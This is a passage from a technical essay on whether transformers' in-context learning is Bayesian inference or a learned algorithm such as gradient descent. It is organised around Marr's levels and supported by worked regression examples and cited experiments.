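For an ideal predictor, a prompt is evidence about the task. No evidence can produce certain posteriors, so the theory implies that prompting can't produce every change in behaviour. Genewein and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and an LSTM, both trained on sequences of 100 tosses from coins with uniformly distributed biases. For each network, they then searched for a short prefix that would give the best predictions on a new set of coins.

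In one case every new coin had a bias of 0.2, so the best policy is to give heads a probability of 0.2 at every toss, whatever has come up so far. An ideal predictor with a uniform prior will come close to this if the prefix is long enough. After a prefix with 20 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts 0.206, and one more head raises that only to 0.214. A prefix of six tosses is too short, because after one head in six it predicts 0.25, and another head raises that to 0.33.

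In the other case, each new coin had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. No prefix of heads and tails, however long, can make the ideal predictor match this task. With a uniform prior, the posterior after h heads in n tosses is proportional to b^h × (1 − b)^(n − h), where b is the bias. This curve has one peak, and the task requires two. After a balanced prefix of three heads and three tails, for example, the posterior peaks at 0.5. After one more head, the ideal predictor gives 0.56 as the probability of heads, while a predictor whose prior contained only the two kinds of coin would give 0.68. The limit comes from the prior, because a balanced prefix would have left a posterior with two peaks if the training coins had never had biases between 1/3 and 2/3.

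Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible prefixes of six tosses, and as expected, none made either network optimal for the single coin. They also tried *soft prompts*, which are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to any token. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to lower the loss while the network's weights stay fixed. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks optimal for the single coin. For the mixture of two coins, no prefix of any type reached the optimum, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25 vectors, but retraining all the weights did.

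The failure on the mixture is consistent with the theory, but the theory does not fully explain it. The proof covers only prefixes made of real tosses, since only these count as evidence about a coin. A soft prompt is unlike any input seen in training, and the proof does not rule out that it could push the network into a state that no sequence of tosses could produce. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could bring even an untrained transformer with random weights fairly close to optimal predictions for the two-coin mixture, although the predictions deteriorated quickly after 50 tosses, the length used for tuning. Bayesian theory does not cover untrained networks, so explaining why a soft prompt works there requires studying the attention layer and its activations.

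### Three versions of the levels view

Several groups of researchers have drawn a conclusion about levels from this kind of argument, but they don't all claim the same thing.

The weakest claim is that the two accounts are compatible. Genewein and colleagues write that researchers can identify specific algorithms, such as gradient descent and ridge regression, in particular settings "without violating the Bayesian view". They reason that a Bayesian mixture can range over a large class of programs, including programs that learn. A single network that carries out gradient descent and whose outputs match the posterior predictive would establish compatibility, but it would not show that either account is true of any other network, including large language models.

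In *Bayes in the age of intelligent machines*, Griffiths makes the stronger claim that different models can coexist at different levels of analysis, "answering different questions". On this view, a prompt conditions the probability distribution that the model learned in pretraining, and which operations do the conditioning is a separate question.

The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper similarly separates "what" from "how". For the "what", they prove that a perfectly pretrained model gives the posterior predictive. The proof doesn't depend on the network's structure, which they think partly explains why LSTMs as well as transformers learned in context in Xie and colleagues' experiments. For the "how", they argue that attention can carry out the Bayesian averaging. They define a variant of attention that gives the exact Bayesian answer for a linear model with Gaussian noise, and they prove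 that ordinary softmax attention approaches it, up to a constant factor, as the prompt grows without limit. These results show what attention can do under fairly special assumptions about the data, but they leave open what a trained network does with a prompt of ordinary length.

Zhang and colleagues' wording also shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. They describe their answer to "what" as a proof that language models *implement* Bayesian model averaging, which they call an algorithm, but the proof concerns only the predictions. If a network must represent each task and its posterior probability to count as Bayesian, the Bayesian account is a claim about mechanism and competes with the learned-algorithm account.

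To support the claim that what a network computes and how it computes it are different questions, researchers need two kinds of evidence about the same network. They need to compare its outputs with the posterior predictive, especially on prompts where other plausible predictors would disagree, and they need to intervene on its activations to find out which steps produce those outputs. The most useful evidence would come from networks that compute the same input-output function by different steps, because knowing the function would then clearly not be enough to identify the steps. As Feder and Urbanke say of their own results, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

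The strongest claim is that the Bayesian ideal explains why the algorithm is there. Griffiths says that Bayesian methods help in understanding why machines do what they do, as well as what they should do. Ku and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Engineers write down a language model's training objective, so an explanation can start from something known, whereas researchers have to guess the function that shaped the human mind. They illustrate this with GPT-4. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. How common a number is matters for predicting text, though it is irrelevant to counting. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* makes a related argument about networks that learn to imitate symbolic models. If a behaviour depends on training towards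 an ideal, then approximating that ideal helps explain the behaviour.

This claim is causal, so a good match between a network and the ideal is not enough to support it. If the ideal explains the algorithm, changing the tasks in the training data should change the network's behavior in the same way that it changes the ideal's. Feder and Urbanke found this with coins and in a harder case, where they trained transformers on two families of sequences with 64 symbols, in which each symbol depended on the one before. In one family, the same symbols tended to be common whatever came before them. In the other, the successors of one symbol revealed nothing useful about the successors of another. The transformers had to predict what follows a symbol on its first appearance in a sequence. After 64 symbols, a transformer trained on the first family beat a uniform guess by 0.79 bits, and it stayed within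 0.015 bits of the ideal in every condition tested. A transformer trained on the second family made nearly uniform predictions, and the ideal can do no better there.

Feder and Urbanke also tested copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed a symbol the last time it appeared. They compared a transformer trained on intact sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn how common each symbol was but could not learn to copy. When the order of symbols carried no information, the first transformer did slightly worse than the second, as the Bayesian ideal predicts. When order carried a lot of information, the first transformer did better by 0.263 bits per prediction after 64 symbols, and the difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors was 0.262 bits. These networks had at most 26 million parameters and saw only artificial sequences. Within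 that setting, the ideal predicted both when copying would help and how large the overall loss would be.

A rival explanation is that transformers learn in context because their attention architecture makes certain algorithms easy, whatever the training tasks. Ku and colleagues note that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind doubt that every behaviour can be explained by its function, and Genewein and colleagues show that even an untrained transformer can easily be made to carry out useful procedures. But their experiments also suggest that training matters. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, so the two architectures started out quite different, yet they behaved almost alike after training on the same coins.

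## Can different algorithms produce the same Bayesian prediction?

In the last of those coin experiments, a transformer and an LSTM ended up making nearly the same predictions despite their different architectures. Linear regression with a single coefficient shows more exactly how different procedures can reach the same Bayesian answer, because we can work out every step by hand.

### One coefficient and two examples

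Suppose that y equals w · x plus noise, where w is a single unknown number. The prior on w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3). The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the posterior predictive, which is the posterior mean of w multiplied by the new x. The posterior mean is

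Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + 1) = (2 + 6) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 8/6 = 1.333

so the Bayesian prediction for x = 3 is 4.

It is a standard result that this posterior mean is also the solution to ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights. The size of the penalty has to be the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is 1 here. Ridge regression therefore looks for the w that minimises

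½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² + w²]

Gradient descent can find this minimum. The gradient is 6w − 8, so with a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, the first three estimates are 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248. Each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1.333, which is about 0.0001 after ten steps.

Another procedure computes the exact answer by processing the examples one at a time. It stores an estimate of w, initially 0, and a precision (one divided by the variance), initially 1. Each example adds x² to the precision. The estimate then moves by x times the prediction error, divided by the new precision. The example (1, 2) raises the precision to 2 and moves the estimate to 1. The example (2, 3) raises the precision to 6. Its prediction error is 3 − 2 = 1, so the estimate becomes 1 + 2/6 = 1.333.

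A third procedure applies the Bayesian formula literally. It lists possible values of w, weights each by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the examples, and averages them. Even a coarse list, from −1 to 4 in steps of 0.5, gives 1.333 to three decimal places. Of the three procedures, only this one stores a set of possible tasks with a probability for each. Someone who saw only the predictions could not tell which procedure produced them.

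Whether two algorithms have the same input-output function depends on what counts as the output. Both procedures give the same best guess, but the full posterior predictive also has a variance, which depends on how much uncertainty about w remains. The example-by-example procedure already tracks this uncertainty, since a precision of 6 means a variance of 1/6 for w. Gradient descent produces only an estimate of w, so it would need a further calculation to find the variance.

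### When gradient descent computes something else

With a step size of 1/6, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the Bayesian answer, 8/6 or 1.333, in a single step, but only because that step size suits this prompt. If the prompt contains only the example (1, 2), the gradient at zero is −2, so the same step size gives 0.333, while the Bayesian answer is 2/(1 + 1) = 1.

One step of gradient descent gives the posterior mean only if the step size is 1/(Σ x_i² + 1), which is 1/6 for the first prompt and 1/2 for the second. A network with one fixed step size can't be right on both, so it computes a different function from the posterior mean. The same is true of the single linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained. Its step size was the best on average across prompts, but the layer is still wrong on most individual prompts.

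Running more steps does not always help. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on this loss converges only if Σ x_i² + 1 is less than 20. A single example with x = 5 brings the sum to 26, and each step then multiplies the error by −1.6, so the estimates get worse. A complete claim that gradient descent gives the Bayesian answer must specify the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the range of prompts.

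### What a trained network matched

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, asked which of these procedures a transformer could carry out. They proved that a single layer can perform any one of four operations: copying numbers to a later position, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a fixed linear map with a constant added. They then combined these operations into learning procedures. To take one gradient step on one example, the network copies x to the position of y, computes w · x, subtracts y, multiplies the error by x, adds the penalty term and updates w. It then copies the new w to the query's position and computes the prediction there.

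For inputs with d dimensions, each step of this construction needs a constant number of layers and a hidden size (the length of the activation vector at each position) proportional to d. Each step of the example-by-example update for ridge regression also needs a constant number of layers, but its hidden size grows with d² because the single precision in the example above becomes a d-by-d matrix, which has 64 entries when d is 8. In both cases, n steps take n times as many layers. The proofs show that networks of these sizes are sufficient, but not that training would find these weights or that a smaller network could not do the same job.

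Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer with a hidden size of 512 on prompts of 40 eight-dimensional examples. For each prompt, they drew a new vector of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero. They compared the trained network with least squares, ridge regression with various penalties, one step of gradient descent on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, and predictors that average the nearest examples.

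One measure of agreement was the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs on randomly drawn prompts and queries. The other compared the textbook method's coefficients with those of a linear rule fitted to the network's predictions for many queries, all following the same examples.

On data without noise, the network's predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares. The squared difference, adjusted for the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, and the other predictors fitted much worse. The most informative prompts had fewer than eight examples, because infinitely many rules then fit perfectly. In two dimensions, for instance, the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2 fits the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), which predict 2, 0 and 1 for the query (1, 0). The least-squares convention is to use the shortest coefficient vector,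 here (1, 1), and the trained network's predictions followed the same convention. The shortest vector is also the posterior mean under a normal prior that is centred on zero and treats all directions alike.

In a further experiment they added noise to the examples, and varied both its variance and the variance of the prior. In every combination, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is exactly the penalty that makes ridge regression Bayesian. (Much shallower networks came closer to other predictors.)

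These results are good evidence about the network's input-output function on prompts like those in training, but they don't show which procedure the network uses to compute it. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs to convergence also finds the shortest coefficient vector that fits the examples. The comparison therefore counts against one step or one pass of gradient descent, but it could not distinguish a long run from the example-by-example update.

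### An unusual use of Marr's levels

Akyürek and colleagues cite Marr and place these behavioural experiments at the computational level, but they describe the aim as identifying the "kind of algorithms" that in-context learning implements. The definitions in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* would place a question about algorithms at the algorithmic level.

Their classification makes more sense given how they define an algorithm. For their measure of agreement, they count anything that maps a set of examples to a predictor as a learning algorithm. In this sense, two programs that always give the same predictions are the same algorithm, and "least squares" names a function. Their computational level then matches one reading of Marr discussed earlier, in which that level describes the function a system in fact computes. They reserve the algorithmic level for how the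 network arrives at its predictions. Their evidence on that comes from a separate search for intermediate quantities in the activations, which they call preliminary.

In this setting, ridge regression and the posterior mean are the same function, so a behavioural match to ridge regression supports the learned-algorithm and Bayesian accounts equally. Describing the match as "the network does ridge regression" makes it sound like separate support for the learned-algorithm account, so it is easy to count the same result twice.

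### Does a transformer select an algorithm?

A disagreement from 2023 is a good test of whether the levels view can settle anything. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, argued that a transformer can choose a learning algorithm to suit the prompt and then run it, much as a statistician would. They proved that transformers can do this in two ways:

- **Validation.** The network sets some examples aside, runs several algorithms on the rest, and uses whichever does best on the examples it set aside.
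- **Testing.** The network first checks a simple property of the examples. If every label is 0 or 1, for instance, it uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and otherwise it uses linear regression.

They applied the validation method to regression problems in which the noise level varies from prompt to prompt, so no single ridge penalty is best for all of them. They proved that with enough examples and dimensions, a suitable transformer comes close to the lowest possible expected error.

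Bai and colleagues also trained a transformer on prompts in 20 dimensions with two noise levels (standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5). At each level it nearly matched ridge regression with the best penalty for that level, while networks trained on only one level did worse on the other. They took good performance on several tasks at once as a sign that the network must be selecting algorithms to some extent.

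Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal disputed this in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. If the task prior covers two families of tasks, the Bayesian prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = β₁ × (prediction for family 1) + β₂ × (prediction for family 2)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of the two families. As examples accumulate, one probability approaches 1 and the average approaches the prediction for that family alone. A network that outputs this average will look as though it has selected an algorithm, but Panwar and colleagues concluded that there is no need to suppose it has.

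Their main experiment used linear regression in ten dimensions without noise. The first coefficient was always 3 in one family of functions and always −3 in the other. The other nine coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both families. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on equal numbers of prompts from each family, and compared it with the Bayesian predictor for each family and with the weighted average of the two predictors. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the average. As Akyürek and colleagues had done, they also worked out the coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions. These were almost identical to those of the average after any number of examples.

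With no examples, the implied first coefficient was close to 0, and it moved towards 3 or −3 as examples were added. The researchers then built prompts in which the first entry of every x was zero, so the examples gave no information about the first coefficient. The implied value then stayed near 0 regardless of the number of examples. When two thirds of the training prompts came from the first family, the implied value stayed near 1, which is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × (−3).

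No task in training had a first coefficient of 0 or 1, so the network cannot have picked one family on these prompts and solved the problem as if that choice were correct. Averaging also gives a lower expected squared error. If both families are equally likely, guessing 0 for the coefficient always gives a squared error of 9, while guessing 3 gives an error of 0 half the time and 36 the other half, which averages 18. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the best predictor hedges while the examples fit several families and specialises only once one family is clear.

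### What remains of the dispute

Part of this disagreement is about what the network computes, since selecting and averaging can give different answers. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) again, but suppose that the noise variance is either 1 or 0.25, with equal probability. Ridge regression gives 1.333 for the higher noise level and 1.524 for the lower one, and the examples raise the probability of the lower level to 0.58. A simple version of validation fits both ridge regressions to (1, 2) alone, which gives 1 and 1.6, and keeps the second because it comes closer on (2, 3). The three policies give three estimates:

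| Policy | Estimate of w |
|---|---|
| Average over both noise levels (Bayesian) | 1.443 |
| Choose the more probable noise level, then use ridge regression | 1.524 |
| Fit on (1, 2) and choose by the error on (2, 3) | 1.6 |

Measurements of a network's outputs can distinguish between such policies, and the experiment with two families favours averaging. Bai and colleagues' account can partly accommodate this result, because their validation method can blend several predictors that do about equally well, and their theorem is about long prompts, where the differences become small. But convergence may be slow, since the bound on the excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, and halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many. Panwar and colleagues, by contrast, found agreement with the Bayesian average at every prompt length.

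Bai and colleagues' other experiment, which mixed regression and classification, can't distinguish between the two views. A label from a continuous distribution almost never equals one of two class labels, so the first label or two make the posterior nearly certain. Averaging and selecting then give the same prediction.

Later experiments have mostly supported averaging as a description of the outputs. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on several families of regression problems closely followed the Bayesian average, and after a few examples came close to a predictor that knew the true family. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) also uses averaging to explain transformers' apparent preference for the simplest adequate hypothesis. The prediction is an average over hypotheses of different complexity, and if the simple one generated the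 data, it gets almost all the weight once the prompt is long enough.

The most precise measurements come from *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), which trained a small transformer on sequences of examples of a hidden rule that maps 16 symbols to one another. In half the sequences, the rule swaps the symbols in pairs, so if A goes to B, B goes to A. In the other half, it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. In one worked case, the probability of the swapping rule is 0.55 after two examples that give little evidence, and rises to 0.95 after a third completes a swap. The network's implied probability was within 0.004 of the exact value on average. However, networks failed on a different type of rule when the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next.

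Dalal and colleagues calculated the probability of the swapping rule from the network's output, although they describe their method as a test of the model's "internal posteriors". For example, if the rule has probability 0.55 and 14 symbols are still unused, the symbol that would complete the swap should get a probability of 0.55 + 0.45/14, or about 0.58. An output of about 0.58 therefore implies a probability of about 0.55 for the rule. Any network with the same outputs would get the same score, whether or not anything in its activations corresponds to the probability of a rule.

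The experiments with two families do not settle the other part of the disagreement, which is how the network reaches its answer. Panwar and colleagues go beyond what the outputs show when they conclude that recognising the task and solving it are "intertwined". Their formula allows intertwined steps but does not require them. A network could solve the problem for each family separately, compute β₁ and β₂, and then combine the results. It could also treat the two families as a single prior with two peaks and average directly over coefficient vectors, without computing the probability of either family. Both procedures give the same predictions. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated transformers as black boxes. Bai and colleagues inferred selection from performance and did not show that their trained networks set examples aside.

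Other papers describe further ways a transformer could make such predictions. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) describes a network that adds up each candidate rule's squared errors and uses a softmax to turn the totals into weights. If the rules are equally probable in advance and the noise is normally distributed, these weights are the exact posterior probabilities. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which each example may follow either of two opposite rules, w or −w. Its construction alternates between estimating which rule each example follows and taking gradient steps on the loss weighted by those estimates.

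*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes a construction that resembles Bayesian averaging but weights each candidate by the exponential of an average of normalised transition probabilities instead of by its posterior probability. The construction's attention patterns look similar to those of trained transformers. If trained transformers do use this method, Bayesian averaging only approximately describes their outputs, and careful measurement should reveal the difference.

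Separating the computational question from the algorithmic one leaves much less to argue about. Bai and colleagues present validation as a promising way to approximate the Bayesian predictor, which makes it a candidate for the algorithmic level. Panwar and colleagues are right that training on a mixture of tasks rewards the weighted average, and that this can explain selection-like behaviour without assuming a special ability to select. But this explains why the network has that input-output function, not how it computes it. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still describes the mechanism that selects the correct rule in context as an open question.

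## What follows when a network's predictions are not the Bayesian ones?

The levels view allows a network to use gradient descent or any other procedure, as long as its predictions come close to the posterior predictive. How close they come is easiest to check when the experimenter has chosen the task prior, and in several such experiments the predictions are not close. A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the network is Bayesian but its prior differs from the one in its training data. Alternatively, the network may be the best approximation to Bayesian prediction that its architecture allows.

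### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. Earlier experiments of this kind used a new vector of coefficients for every prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead drew M vectors from a normal distribution before training, and each training prompt used one of them.

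They compared the networks with two predictors, each of which is ideal for a different prior. If only the listed tasks are possible, Bayes' rule gives each listed vector w a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y_i − w · x_i)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the best prediction uses the weighted average of the vectors. This *training-task predictor* has the lowest possible expected loss on the training data. If every vector from the normal distribution is possible, the best predictor is ridge regression.

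The training-task predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates. In the earlier one-coefficient prompt, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the noise variance is 1. If the training list contains only w = 0.5 and w = 2, the training-task predictor gives w = 2 a weight of 0.93 and estimates 1.90, while ridge regression estimates 1.33. If the examples come from an unlisted task with w = 1.3, a longer prompt will bring the ridge estimate closer to 1.3 but the training-task predictor's estimate closer to 2, the listed value nearest to 1.3.

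With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformers' errors closely matched those of the training-task predictor, and the transformers did badly on new tasks. With longer lists, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the training-task predictor still did much worse.

To test whether the networks had seen each task too few times to learn the list, Raventós and colleagues trained on more prompts from the same lists. The extra training made an eight-layer network's predictions less like ridge regression's when the list had between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, but more like them when it had 32,768 or more. For a four-layer network, this effect reversed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training for four times as long did not move the reversal point.

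Raventós and colleagues call the networks above this threshold non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. This claim is narrower than their title suggests, because ridge regression is Bayesian for a Gaussian prior. It is still a problem for the argument that training on prediction leads to the posterior predictive, since that argument concerns the prior in the training data. The networks converged to predictions with a higher training loss than those of the training-task predictor, and more training did not correct this.

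### Temporary and lasting departures

Some departures from the training-task predictor disappear with further training. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and tracked the networks' errors throughout training. Networks with 128 to 2,048 training tasks first did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, then got worse at them. By the end, their predictions lay between those of the two reference predictors. Networks with 4,096 or more training tasks still matched ridge regression when training ended.

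Panwar and colleagues also found that networks departed from Bayesian predictions on nonlinear functions. Each function combined ten of the 55 possible products of two input entries. This allowed about 29 billion sets of ten, of which training used at most 5,000. As the number of training sets grew, the networks did better on new sets and worse on familiar ones, until the errors were almost identical. A Bayesian predictor for the training sets would have remained more accurate on those sets than on new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* likewise reports a shift from memorising to generalising in every setting it examined.

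Gibson and colleagues explain why only some departures from the Bayesian predictions last. Depending on the number of training chains, their networks either identified the chain behind a sequence or estimated its transition probabilities afresh. Estimation first appeared at about 94 chains. Above that number, the networks took longer to switch from estimation to identification as the number of chains grew, and an extrapolation suggests that above roughly 7,000 chains they would never switch.

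The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns to estimate or to memorise first during training. Learning to estimate takes about the same time for any number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more of them. When Gibson and colleagues made estimation slower to learn without changing the architecture, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold.

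They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified model of the part of the network that identifies chains, the threshold fell by a factor of ten when they removed one layer from the component that turns a chain's internal code into predictions.

It is harder to say whether the departures that Raventós and colleagues found are permanent. In their four-layer networks, predictions came closest to ridge regression later in training when the task list was longer, with the time growing roughly as the square root of M. Above 1,024 tasks this pattern no longer held, and the networks were still moving towards ridge regression when training ended. Raventós and colleagues take this change as evidence that something other than undertraining causes the departures, although a finite experiment cannot rule out a later reversal.

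### The best that a single layer can do

The networks that match ridge regression are Bayesian for some prior, but a single linear attention layer is not, even when every prompt has new coefficients and training is perfect. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best such layer performs one step of gradient descent. Their proof shows that the layer's expected loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the coefficients it effectively uses and those of ridge regression. Training therefore pushes the layer towards the Bayesian answer, but the layer cannot reach it, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix computed from the inputs and the layer can only multiply and add.

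No fixed step size suits every prompt, as the earlier one-coefficient example showed. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for the best layer. For one coefficient, n examples, and normally distributed inputs, prior and noise, each with variance 1, the formula gives a best step size of 1/(n + 3). With seven examples, the step size is 0.1 and the average squared error in predicting a new y is 1.30, compared with 1.16 for the Bayesian predictor. Noise in the new y, which no predictor can avoid, accounts for 1 of each total.

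Wu and colleagues prove that the layer's error is nearly as low as the Bayesian error when prompts are about as long as those in training, but it can be noticeably higher at other lengths. Their version of the layer divides Σ x_i y_i by the number of examples and multiplies the result by a learned constant, which is 0.7 after training on prompts of seven examples. On very long prompts, its estimate therefore settles at 70% of the true coefficient, whereas ridge regression converges on the true value.

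Inputs often vary more in some directions than in others. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that the best layer takes shorter steps in the directions where inputs vary more. The step sizes reflect the training distribution as a whole, so they cannot adjust to an unusual prompt.

Larger networks can come closer to the Bayesian predictions. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on noise-free data, for which the Bayesian answer is least squares. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, so they predicted as if the data contained noise. Networks with eight or more layers came closest to least squares.

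How close a network's predictions come to the Bayesian ones also depends on the type of network. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) compares a linear transformer with a selective state-space model, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary of it. As the number of training tasks grew, the state-space model's error fell almost to the Bayesian minimum, while the transformer's levelled off above it.

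### Changing the prior

One could keep the Bayesian account by saying that the networks of Raventós and colleagues have a Gaussian prior. Above the threshold, this describes their predictions well. A variation of the experiment also gives it some support. When the researchers drew the listed tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the networks approached the Bayesian predictor for that distribution, so they don't simply have a built-in preference for ridge regression. They behaved as if they had inferred what kind of distribution the tasks came from.

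However, a Bayesian who knows the list should use it, so the Gaussian prior does not explain why the network ignores information that would improve its training loss. Below the threshold, there is also a range in which the networks match neither predictor. Raventós and colleagues tried to describe the networks in this range with a blurred version of the list, which replaces each listed vector with a small normal distribution around it. The networks did better than this predictor even when it used the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. That excludes one family of priors, but others may fit.

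Gradient descent seems to offer a more general way to change the prior. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) used an older result to show that, in linear regression, any number of gradient steps gives exactly the most probable coefficients under some Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. When the posterior is Gaussian, these coefficients are also the posterior mean, so a network that takes one gradient step would be Bayesian under that prior.

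The difficulty is that this prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs in the prompt. With one coefficient and a start at zero, one step of size η gives the same estimate as ridge regression with

penalty = 1/η − Σ x_i²

If the step size is 0.1 and the squared inputs sum to 5, the penalty is 5. If they sum to 1, the penalty is 9. With a noise variance of 1, these penalties correspond to prior variances of 0.20 and 0.11, so no single Gaussian prior fits both prompts. When the squared inputs sum to more than 10, the penalty is negative and corresponds to no prior. This happens in about 19% of prompts with seven normally distributed inputs of variance 1, for which 0.1 is the best step size. After a second gradient step, the penalties for the first two prompts still differ, at 1.67 and 4.26.

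A non-Gaussian prior would not help either, because with normal noise of known variance, only a Gaussian prior makes the posterior mean a fixed multiple of Σ x_i y_i for given inputs. A prior that varied with the inputs would misdescribe the tasks, since the coefficients in the training data are independent of the inputs. Calculating such a prior would also require knowing the step size, so it would just be another way of writing down the algorithm.

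*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) criticises applying Grant and colleagues' result to networks that learn formal languages. It points out that the proof covers only linear regression with Gaussian assumptions, and that even if stopping early did amount to a prior, that prior might not be the intended one.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* concerns a variant of gradient descent for estimating the proportions of a mixture. One step approximates the Bayesian estimate on short sequences but is less accurate on longer ones. A few more steps bring the estimate closer to the Bayesian one, but running the procedure to convergence gives a worse estimate that ignores the prior. Stopping after the right number of steps can therefore partly substitute for a prior, but that number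 has to be found.

### Adding constraints

The other way to keep the Bayesian account is to say that the network is as close to the posterior predictive as its architecture permits. Panwar and colleagues suggest this is why small transformers resemble gradient descent, and cognitive scientists use a similar idea when they call human behaviour resource-rational.

For the single linear layer, the idea works very well. The best step size in Mahankali and colleagues' proof is

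η = E[ŵ · Σ x_i y_i] / E[|Σ x_i y_i|²]

where ŵ is the ridge regression answer and E is the average over training prompts. This is the multiple of Σ x_i y_i that comes closest to the Bayesian answer on average. It follows from the training distribution and the architecture, so one can calculate it before training a network. The Gaussian prior with a varying penalty offers no such prediction, because one has to know the step size already.

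Whether this is still a computational-level explanation depends on how one reads Marr. If the computational level describes the function a system actually computes, then "one gradient step of size 0.1" belongs there, because it specifies an output for every prompt. Calculating the step size η requires knowing which functions the layer can compute, but not the order of its operations or whether it ever forms w. If the computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the architecture does not belong there, and Griffiths and colleagues would put the explanation on one of their levels between the computational and the algorithmic. This second answer seems better to methodologically minded readers of Marr, because the limit on which functions the layer can compute explains much of its behavior.

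In another result, Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule behind the training data with a nonlinear one, such as a neural network with random weights. The Bayesian predictor for such data can be very different from ridge regression, but the best single layer still performs one step of gradient descent for linear regression. The architecture thus determines the form of the algorithm, leaving the Bayesian predictor to set only the step size.

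The prior can also determine whether depth is useful. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, fixed the total amount of information that the examples in a prompt can pass on, and asked whether spreading it over several layers helps. It doesn't help with a Gaussian prior, because the uncertainty that remains after a measurement is the same whatever the result, so there is no benefit in waiting for one result before choosing what to measure next. With a tree-shaped prior, deeper networks do better because an early result shows which branch to examine. Trained networks behaved as this theory predicts.

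Constraints explain less about networks trained on a fixed list of tasks. Capacity seems to matter, since Raventós and colleagues' larger network has about eight times as many weights as the smaller one and a threshold about eight times as high. Making the small network wider or deeper also raised its threshold. But widening the large network had no effect, and penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold without changing the architecture.

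The temporary departures are a clearer counterexample. A network that matches ridge regression halfway through training and later moves towards the training-task predictor was always able to represent something closer to the Bayesian answer. The same is true of Gibson and colleagues' networks between the two thresholds. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* bounds a network's distance from the Bayesian predictor by one term for limited size and another for limited pretraining data, but neither term describes how the network changes during training. One could count the length of training as a further constraint, but if researchers may add whatever limits fit the results, any network will count as "optimal within its constraints".

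### Which disagreements are about levels?

A network whose predictions match ridge regression might use gradient descent or update its estimate one example at a time. These two accounts differ at the algorithmic level, and both are compatible with the claim that the network computes the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior.

When a network trained on 32,768 tasks is given new tasks, its answers are closer to those of ridge regression than to those of the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. The Bayesian account that follows from the training loss is therefore wrong about how the network behaves on new tasks. Calling the network "Bayesian with a Gaussian prior" describes its outputs more accurately, but it changes the claim about what the network computes.

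The single linear layer's prediction also differs from the Bayesian one. After one example, (1, 2), a gradient step of size 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.2, while the posterior mean is 1. The posterior mean can still be the ideal solution to the layer's problem, and it helps to explain the step size. But a layer that outputs 0.2 does not compute the posterior mean, and distinguishing what the layer computes from how it computes it does not remove that difference.

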